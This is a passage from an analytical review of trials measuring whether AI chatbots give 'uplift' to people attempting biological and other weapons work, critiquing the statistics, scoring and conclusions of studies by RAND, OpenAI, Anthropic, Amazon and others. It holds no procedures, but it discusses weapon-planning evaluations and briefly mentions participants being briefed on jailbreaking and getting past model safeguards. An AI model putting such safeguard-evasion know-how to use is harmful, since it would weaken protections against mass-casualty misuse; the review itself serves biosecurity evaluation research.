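**Outdated models.** Recruiting participants, running a trial and scoring it can take longer than the gap between model releases, and repeating it on a new model requires new participants. A null result for an old model is weak evidence about its successor. A positive result is more informative, because a newer model will usually help at least as much unless its safeguards are stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to past trials. That could help eventually, but it needs many comparable trials, and few of the nine evaluations they list would be usable.

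### Description or hypothesis testing

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject much of this statistical approach. They argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because participants vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They prefer detailed observations of what people do at each step, which mistakes they make and how they respond to the model. They add that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

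Observing volunteers can reveal problems that a success rate can't. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. A trial would have recorded only that some people failed. The error suggests a possible safeguard, which is for models to refuse to give instructions for operating specific laboratory equipment. It also suggests that a model without this flaw would give more uplift.

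Their argument against testing is weaker. Trials assign people at random because people vary, and more variation calls for a larger trial. Without a comparison group, no one can tell whether a volunteer who succeeds with a chatbot would have succeeded without it. Developers also face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model or add safeguards, and they cite uplift studies when making them.

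One proposed rule of thumb bases sample size on an attacker's persistence. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with the model should have about 100 people, so that researchers can see successes that occur about 1% of the time. But at that success rate, 100 people would have only a 63% chance of producing even one success, and a 95% chance would require about 300. Testing 100 people once each also misses what one attacker could learn from failures over 100 attempts. And one success in the group with the model would not be evidence of uplift unless the control group was large enough to show how often people succeed without it.

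Their objection is most convincing for small studies. A trial with ten people can't settle whether a model gives uplift, and a significance test would only make it look as if it could. Such a study is more useful for describing what happened and finding problems with the task. Larger trials can serve these purposes and also test for uplift, and *Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews alongside the main outcome. Romero-Severson and colleagues partly accept the need for scale. They recommend running one or more large, rigorous experiments to find out exactly where models help, then developing cheaper tests of those points for new models.

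## What studies of written tasks have found

In most uplift trials on weapons, participants write an attack plan, a laboratory procedure or answers to a set of questions, but don't carry anything out. Experts judge the written work, or it is scored against an answer key. The first two trials with proper control arms appeared in early 2024. The models they tested are now far out of date, but the trials still show how refusals and significance tests can affect a result.

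### RAND's plans by small teams

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three researchers to play attackers planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Three extra teams without the usual mix of skills tried one of the scenarios with a model.

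Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws), once for its biology and once for its operations. The final score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which suits a task that fails if either half fails. A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5.

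Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model (p = 0.64). The internet-only teams scored 0.22 points higher on average, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. If these figures compare the four internet-only teams with the eight regular teams that had a model, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points. This makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a moderate one is still plausible. Mouton and colleagues say that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model.

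Refusals make the result harder to interpret. The models had safeguards, and the teams' briefing included advice on jailbreaking, so teams may have spent some of their 80 hours getting the models to answer at all. The null result therefore doesn't show that the models knew too little to help. According to AI CERTs, the highest score in the study went to one of the extra teams, whose members knew a lot about language models but had little biological or operational experience. This was one team on one scenario and it could easily have been lucky, but its score is what one would expect if refusals had held the other teams back.

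Mouton and colleagues conclude that the models of the time could not assist with planning a biological attack, though they did not measure how far short the models fell. Their conclusion seems too strong for a comparison of 12 teams using models that sometimes refused requests.

### OpenAI's experts and students

The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 100 individuals. Fifty were biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 were student-level participants who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it, in a supervised session of up to five hours. A specialist who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4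 scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a second specialist confirmed the scores.

| Average gain with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

The experts gained more than the students, but OpenAI had given them a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version. Either expertise or the different model could explain the gap, so the result doesn't show that expertise helps people use a model. GPT-4 saved no time, and the gains in completeness are doubtful because a model writes down every detail, while a person searching the web may find a detail and not record it.

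None of the gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift". How reassuring this is depends on how strict OpenAI's threshold for significance was. It tested several outcomes in two groups and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. With ten tests, for example, each result has to reach the 0.5% level instead of 5%. Gupta and colleagues, in their summary of earlier trials, list OpenAI's result as not significant after correction, which suggests that some comparison would have been significant without it.

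The correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. With 25 people in each arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations at the 5% level. At the 0.5% level, the gain has to be about 1.0 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. The correction is probably appropriate for deciding whether GPT-4 was proven dangerous. For an early warning, which is what OpenAI said it wanted, a consistent but uncertain gain is worth acting on.

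OpenAI seems to have partly agreed. It also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, which it considered a more concerning level. On almost every task, more people in the GPT-4 groups reached that score, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 without refusals may increase experts' access to information about biological threats. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both studies were too limited to be conclusive and were more useful as guides to better research.

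### Novices and biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on later models. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six test sets over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task from one of two other test sets, with or without models, for up to 13 hours.

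Participants in the model arm could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. These models had their ordinary safeguards. Participants in the control arm had to avoid Google's AI answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each condition, and it is larger than the ratio of the success rates. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but people with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

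The results varied a lot between task sets:

| Task set | Novices with models | Comparison scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 27.7% | Novices with internet 5.1%, experts with internet 22.2% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 41.3% | Novices with internet 10.4%, experts with internet 31.0%, average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | Experts with internet 32.5%, model alone 49.2% |
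| General biology research skills | 42.2% | Model alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 27.8% | Average model alone 10.7%, best model alone 21.1% |
| Long virology project | 53.4% | Novices with internet 58.2% |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the result is less striking given that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the sets.

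The virology project was the only set on which models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the scientific paper that the project relied on. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks may come from finding the right source, as in the test described earlier in which searchers get a folder of every page they need. The evidence is thin because only about 15 people did the project. One part of the project also left out an instruction that its marking scheme relied on, so the researchers dropped 3 of that part's 10 marking criteria for the human participants.

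The study's finding on safeguards is weaker than its finding on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. They had a language model search participants' writing for such complaints, but people may meet a refusal without mentioning it. The same analysis recorded model refusals for 22% of the control arm, who had no models. The percentages for participants with models also fit a total of 77, more than the number of people in the study. The safeguards may well have been easy to get past, but these figures are poor evidence for it.

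### Why novices did worse than the models

The novices' answers left out most of what the model could contribute. On most of the sets, a model working alone scored higher than the novices who could consult it. In the molecular biology set, participants would have nearly doubled their score by copying the best model's answers.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of comparison. Nobody knows in advance which of several models will do best, so a novice who gets conflicting answers has to choose. In the pathogen set, the novices scored almost exactly the same as the average model, roughly what they would have scored by picking one model's answer at random. About half of the participants with models expressed uncertainty when comparing the models' answers. More than four in five tried to check the answers, but checking is difficult without knowing the subject. Zhang and colleagues found that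 people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. When people with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. If errors were independent, a procedure that relied on three such answers from people with models would be entirely right only about 9% of the time.

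People who get better at using models could gain much more than these participants did, even if the models never improve, which would raise the risk. But a novice who can't recognise a good answer will also act on bad ones, which would lower it. A wrong answer on a test loses only the marks for that question, but in a laboratory it can waste weeks of work and materials.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with models outscored even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues credit the back-and-forth between person and model. A simpler possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from the set posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

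### When the model misleads experts

Deferring to a model helps only if the model is right. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes a test in which the model was usually wrong. Esvelt had contributed to a report arguing that releasing mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, could be catastrophic. Most of the report's authors had initially doubted this. Before the report came out, Esvelt asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict what would happen if someone released such a bacterium.

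Ten trained biologists were randomly assigned to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search for an hour, and two to use only web search. Those with the model averaged 28.5 points out of 100, and those without it averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36 on the same marking scheme. With only two people in the control group, the difference between the groups means very little. It is more informative that the biologists with the model did no better than the article.

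They did badly mostly because they largely accepted the model's claim that mirror bacteria would be unable to grow for lack of food. Then Esvelt questioned the same model himself. He tried not to give away any answers, but he asked for examples and told it to reconsider its claims whether or not they were right. The model's summary of that conversation scored 80.2. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about 5 even with his questioning.

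Esvelt, who already knew the answer, scored 80 with the model, while experts who didn't know it scored 28.5 with the same model. A reader who saw only Esvelt's conversation would have greatly overestimated how much the model could help other biologists, let alone novices. Many published transcripts also come from specialists who already know the answer.

The study has weaknesses besides its size. Esvelt acknowledges that his questions may have given hints despite his efforts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked all the answers, including its own. The models are also two years old. The result shows little about what current models would tell a biologist about a new threat, but it is good evidence that a model's confident mistake can mislead people with relevant training.

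### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic publishes its trial results in system cards, the reports developers release about a model's tests and safeguards. Gupta and colleagues summarize some of the earlier trials. A 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift. In 2025, trials with eight to ten people in each group gave ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, uplift in tasks about acquiring biological weapons contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

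For Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, Anthropic reported a ratio of 1.97 among people with PhDs who worked on a procedure for reconstructing a virus. The ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53, but the trials set different tasks, and a ratio depends heavily on how well people do without the model. Someone with a PhD who scores 50% unaided, for example, can't exceed a ratio of 2. The lower ratio therefore doesn't mean that the newer model helps less.

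The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, describes a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. The reported average scores were 0.64 for people with the model and 0.37 for people with only the internet. In the terms used earlier:

U = 0.64 / 0.37 ≈ 1.73

D = 0.64 − 0.37 = 0.27

The scores of 0.37 and 0.64 are average shares of the available marks, so they don't show that the chance of success rose from 37% to 64%, or that the model makes an attack 1.73 times as likely to work. An average of 0.64 could come from a group in which 64% of the plans were perfect and the rest were blank, or from one in which every plan got 64% of the marks but would fail because it lacked one essential step.

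The ratio also depends on how many marks the scheme gives for things that every biologist writes down with or without a model. Suppose a fifth of the marks were of this kind. If the examiners removed them and rescaled the rest, the averages would become 0.55 and about 0.21, and the ratio would rise from 1.73 to about 2.6, even though the plans were the same.

Anthropic's reviewers did not consider even the best of the Mythos Preview plans fully viable. In March 2025, the company reported that the highest-scoring plan in an earlier trial with novices still contained critical mistakes that would have led to failure. If every plan in both groups would fail as written, the model raised the scores but not the success rate. That probably understates the risk from trained biologists, who might find and correct mistakes once they started work. It would be useful for these trials to give the participants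 who wrote the best plans a second session to find their own errors, with and without the model.

### Amazon's trial

The July 2026 trial by Gupta and colleagues is by far the largest of these studies, with 527 participants. It found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Biology showed the least sign of uplift, although experts rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted biological plans as expert-level. The share was 26% for nuclear smuggling, which also showed no material uplift.

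The finding of "no material uplift" rests on a demanding standard, because a gain had to be both statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. OpenAI's experts gained 0.88 points in accuracy on a scale from 1 to 10, just short of the 0.9 points that make up a tenth of the range. The gain of 0.27 in the Mythos Preview trial would have met the standard easily, if its marks are at all comparable. In at least one of the four weapon domains, Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant changes in opposite directions, depending on whether people used the model to write a plan or to revise one, so a model can make some aspects of a plan worse.

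Unlike the other studies, this one asked reviewers directly for the probability that a plan would work. Their answers show how uncertain such judgements are:

| Average estimate for model-assisted biological plans | Technical experts | Security experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker releases the agent as intended | 7% | 25% |
| Attack causes mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% |

The two panels read the same plans, but their estimates of mass casualties differ by a factor of more than seven. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which put biology below their 4% threshold. Using the lower figure is reasonable if the science and the operation both have to work, but it also makes a worrying finding less likely. The average of the two panels would have been about 11%, which is above the threshold.

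The threshold is based on few events. Gupta and colleagues derived it from a database of 89 biological plots, none of which caused 100 casualties, using the four that caused at least ten. They describe 4% as a reasonable upper bound. The 2% threshold for radiological weapons came from a single case. None of these estimates measures uplift by itself, since a plan made with a search engine might also exceed the threshold.

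### What the pattern supports

The trials on models from 2023 found no significant gain, while several later trials found large gains. Better models are surely part of the reason. But the participants, tasks, safeguards and scoring also changed, so comparing the trials can't show how much of the difference in results is due to the models.

The best-supported conclusion is that novices with models from mid-2025 or later can answer difficult biology questions much better than novices with search alone. The evidence that people also write better attack plans is more mixed. Anthropic found sizeable gains for biologists with PhDs, but Gupta and colleagues found no material gain in biology for people who had not finished a degree in the field. People with more training may be better at getting and recognising good answers, but differences in the model or the marking could explain the results equally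 well.

These findings make "it is all on the internet" a weaker reply in a dispute over a published example than it was in 2024, because even if the information is public, novices with search often fail to find it or put it together. None of the trials shows that any participant could carry out what they wrote. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on Zhang and colleagues' study and a laboratory trial, points out that this limit matters less if a novice designs an experiment with a model and pays trained staff or an automated laboratory to do the work, but nobody has tested that combination.

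### Checking developers' trials from outside

Outsiders can check some of a developer's arithmetic. For example, the group sizes Gupta and colleagues list add up to 531, not 527, a tiny discrepancy that may have an innocent cause. Outsiders can also work out whether a headline number is an odds ratio, a ratio of marks or a ratio of success rates.

The most important parts of these studies are not public. OpenAI withheld its full tasks and marking schemes because publishing them could help an attacker, and any responsible developer would also withhold participants' plans. Without those plans, outsiders can't tell whether a "critical error" was really critical, or whether a stricter reviewer would have found more. Gupta and colleagues don't name the model they tested, so an independent team couldn't repeat the trial. They also give no scores from the retest that followed the developer's changes.

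Anthropic and Amazon have both published unwelcome results, which is evidence that developers don't simply hide them. But the published results don't show how many trials the developers ran and never reported, or whether they chose the marking scheme after seeing the plans.

Zhang and colleagues, who work mostly at the evaluation company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, show that outsiders can run their own trial on public models. They can't do this before a release, or test a closed model with its safeguards off unless the developer agrees. In those cases, an independent body could hold the plans and have new experts re-mark a random sample without seeing the original scores or knowing who had used the model. If their marks were close to the developer's, readers would have much better reason to believe a figure such as 0.64 against 0.37.

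## What studies in the laboratory have found

Someone who lacks tacit knowledge can follow correct instructions and still fail, like the owner who cracks the drum while removing a seized bearing. Laboratory work depends on many such skills. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the example of working out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time, which nobody can learn from a textbook alone.

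Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) point out in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people use "tacit knowledge" for almost any know-how an experiment requires. It can mean a steady hand or the ability to spot unhealthy cells, but also plain facts that everybody in a laboratory knows and nobody writes down. A chatbot could supply the unwritten facts and perhaps judge a photograph of the cells, but it can't do the physical work. Researchers at RAND argued in 2025 that models can put much of this supposedly tacit knowledge into words. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, add that the simplest route to misusing biology takes only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak barrier.

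Written tests can't settle this. Someone has to put novices in a laboratory, give some of them a model, and see what they produce.

### A ten-person pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a small study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria take up a gene and produce a protein, a task that takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

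| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test found the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues say that these results are consistent with uplift, but they are equally consistent with no uplift. Five people made the protein. If o1 had made no difference, at least three of those five would have been in the o1 group half the time by chance. The experts also helped participants, sometimes with the wording of a prompt, so the figures don't show what either group could have done alone. Some participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

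### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects, so many had been taught some biology even though they were new to laboratory work.

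An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks. The companies' safety classifiers, separate filters that screen requests and answers, were off. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI answers in search results for the internet-only group. Four people in that group later admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

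Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told participants what to produce but not how. They provided no protocols and no lessons beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to chatbots, and the list of available materials included some that were of no use. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who tested the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

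The five tasks were safe stand-ins for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core series: keeping human cells alive and multiplying (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and using cells to make a harmless virus (virus production). The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
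|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks in advance as the trial's main outcome. Nine people completed all three, four with models and five without, though some summaries of the trial say that nobody did. It is notable that 5 of 76 novices succeeded in eight weeks with no teacher and no AI. However, they had a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and they completed the tasks separately, not as one project.

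### What the intervals allow

The risk ratio of 0.79 is almost useless on its own because it comes from only four successes in the group with models and five in the internet group. Two more successes with models would have pushed it above 1. The interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, is more useful. If the unaided success rate is the internet group's 6.6%, the rate with models could be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. So the models may have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. A fivefold increase, from 6.6% to 33%, is very unlikely.

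Hong and colleagues had planned for higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The trial rules out that 21.6-point increase, since the interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, but it doesn't rule out the expected ratio of about 2.1. Readers may therefore call the result a clear negative or inconclusive, depending on whether they compare differences or ratios.

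The researchers calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. That seems a little too strong, because the trial would probably have missed a doubling, which most people would consider substantial if the product were a weapon.

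The evidence for cell culture is better but still not firm. The 13.5-point gain just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059) on a one-sided test for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. Half of the group with models had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without correcting for multiple tests, so one of these results could be due to chance. But the higher success rate, earlier finish and fewer attempts all favor the group with models.

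After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit happens to match the one for the main outcome, but it comes from a different calculation.)

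For the core sequence, the same analysis gives 1.32, although only four people with models completed it, against five without. This can happen because the analysis uses results from each task to help estimate the others. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, so the analysis treats their lower completion count as mostly chance. That is sensible when the tasks are alike. If the models helped with cells but not with DNA, the method would partly hide the difference, and nobody can complete the core sequence without the DNA.

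### Why people got further but didn't finish more often

Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to finishing it. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the group with models than in the group without. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports 16 of 17 steps instead.

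This is weaker evidence of a benefit than it sounds, because the steps aren't separate tests. Anybody who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, and the same people attempted every task. A few people who were more able or energetic could therefore put their group ahead on nearly every step. For each task, the researchers estimated the probability that models helped people get further. These estimates ranged from 81% to 96% and are a better summary of the results.

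The result can also depend on the standard researchers set for success. In virus production, 14 people with models met that standard, against 9 without. But only ten people in each group reached the registered halfway milestone, which measured something different. The researchers had lowered the standard for success after the sessions ended, because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have done it to favour one group, but the change makes the 14-to-9 lead harder to interpret.

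The gap between progress and completion is partly due to arithmetic. Active Site points out that the chance of completing the whole sequence is the product of the chances for each task, so very few people finish and one or two lucky ones can change the result a lot. Early steps have many more successes to compare.

The rest of the explanation is probably molecular cloning. Completing the core sequence required both cloning and virus production. Nine people without models produced the virus, and five of them also completed the cloning task. More people produced the virus with models (14), but only four of them also completed the cloning task.

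The models gave their worst advice on cloning. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and materials, and the models often suggested wrong ones. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice who followed a chatbot's instructions for feeding cells could see within days whether the cells were alive, but a wrong DNA fragment looks the same as a right one in the tube.

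### What participants found helpful

In both groups, participants named YouTube as helpful more often than any single AI model. This fits the idea that people learn manual skills best by watching. However, the participants with access to models used them more often than any one website and could divide their votes among several chatbots, so the chatbots together might have received more votes than YouTube.

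Between the second and eighth weeks of the study, people who had the models came to think the models helped less, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the users were probably disappointed with the models and not with the work in general.

In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to compare heavy and light users, the number of tokens (roughly, the amount of text) a participant exchanged with the models didn't reliably predict success, but their score on a test of non-verbal reasoning did. A score one standard deviation above average was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success, and access to the models was associated with about 1.8 times the odds. Natural ability apparently mattered at least as much as AI, though participants weren't given the reasoning test until the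 end of the study, and some never took it.

### Was tacit knowledge the barrier?

The trial found roughly the reverse of what would be expected if people were held back by a lack of tacit skill and models couldn't convey it. In that case, the models should have helped least with cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. They should have helped most with choosing DNA fragments, which is done on paper.

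This gives some support to RAND's argument that models can put tacit knowledge into words. But more than half of the participants without models also succeeded at cell culture, a much higher rate than Hong and colleagues had expected. Those participants seem to have learned the skill from videos and web pages. The trial is therefore better evidence that novices can learn such skills without a teacher than that they need a model.

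*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier. This suggests that the models failed partly on knowledge that could be written down. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

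A better chatbot would change little if the novices failed because they lacked manual skill, but it could change a lot, and perhaps suddenly, if they failed because the chatbot gave them the wrong list of fragments. Accuracy compounds over a set of choices as it does over the steps of a procedure. If errors are independent, a chatbot that gets each choice right 70% of the time will get five choices all right 17% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each choice to 95% raises that figure to 77%.

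The trial's figures suggest a rough limit on the gain from fixing this one problem. If perfect advice had helped all 14 people who produced the virus to complete cloning too, 18% of the group would have completed the core sequence, a little under three times the internet group's rate. A larger gain would require better results at virus production too, or more time. Current models might make that possible, but the evidence so far is about the quality of their advice, and nobody knows how many more novices would finish.

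### Benchmarks against practice

Hong and colleagues see their result as a gap between test scores and practical usefulness. Models had done extremely well on written biology tests. One of the trial's authors wrote in a post published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices' accuracy on written questions more than tripled when Zhang and colleagues gave them models of about the same generation. The trial's interval for completing the laboratory tasks excludes an effect that large.

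Comparing models' scores on written tests with novices' results in the laboratory is informative but not quite fair to the models. Experts write the test questions, using the right terms and including the relevant facts. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which facts are relevant, and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The gap may therefore have more to do with the user's expertise than with any difference between written questions and laboratory work. A skilled biologist asking the same model about the same cells might get much more useful help.

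Learning to use the models might close some of the gap. Participants had four hours of general training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph to ChatGPT or Gemini, although a picture of a dish of cells is probably more useful to a chatbot than a beginner's description. Hong and colleagues accept that their study may underestimate what more proficient novices could do. But practice alone doesn't seem to be enough, because these participants had eight weeks of daily practice and ended up with a lower opinion of the models, and those who used them more didn't do clearly better. Showing people specific things to try, such as photographing unfamiliar equipment, might work better, and a future trial could easily test this.

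The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and today's are far more capable on nearly every test, so the trial is still good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about current ones. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than a written exam is, but they test the models alone, so they don't measure what a person could achieve with a model's help.

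### Novices or trained people

Another objection is that the trial should have tested trained people rather than novices. Someone with a biology degree knows what to ask, notices bad advice and already has practical laboratory skills. If that person lacks only one or two pieces of knowledge, a model that supplies them could be enough for the person to succeed. Trained people would then benefit from each improvement in models before novices do, and a policy adopted only after novices succeed would come too late. Some of the best-known past attempts to make biological weapons also involved trained people, including the lead scientist of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme.

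Whether novices or trained people add more risk depends on how many of each would attempt an attack and how much a model helps them, so the common argument that there are far more novices doesn't settle the question. Suppose 100 untrained people and one trained person want to attempt the same attack. If a model raises each novice's chance of success from zero to 0.1%, it adds 0.1 expected successes. If it raises the trained person's chance from 5% to 15%, it also adds 0.1. With different numbers, either group could add ten times as much risk as the other, and nobody has good estimates of these numbers.

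Trained people are worth testing whoever is right in that argument, because there is already one large trial of novices and there seems to be no published laboratory trial that compares trained people with and without a model. The nearest thing is a demonstration in OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, where GPT-5 worked to improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA, in collaboration with a biosecurity start-up. Such work can show that a model has useful ideas for professionals, but it can't show uplift without a control arm.

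Trained people are harder to study because their experience varies widely. A doctoral student and a professor with 20 years of laboratory experience are both experts, and in a small trial a few veterans in one group could decide the result. One solution is to have each person do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with the model and one without, in random order. Researchers can then compare each person's two results, though practice from the first task carries over into the second.

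### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes their answers.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
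|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected the models to more than double the success rate. Virologists' forecasts of how many novices would succeed were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their two medians imply the smallest effect from the models, a ratio of about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate Hong and colleagues later calculated. The groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, so the results don't show that virologists are bad at forecasting.

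Forecasters also estimated the chance that human activity, whether an accident or an attack, would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. This modest change seems right, because the result excluded only large effects.

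In their most useful question, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely an outbreak would be if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with newer models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without them. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with roughly twice the likelihood of an outbreak.

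A fivefold uplift needn't mean a fivefold risk, because much of the risk doesn't depend on how well novices do in a laboratory. Accidents by professionals are one example. If s is the share of the risk that rises in step with novices' success, a fivefold uplift multiplies the total by:

(1 − s) + 5s = 1 + 4s

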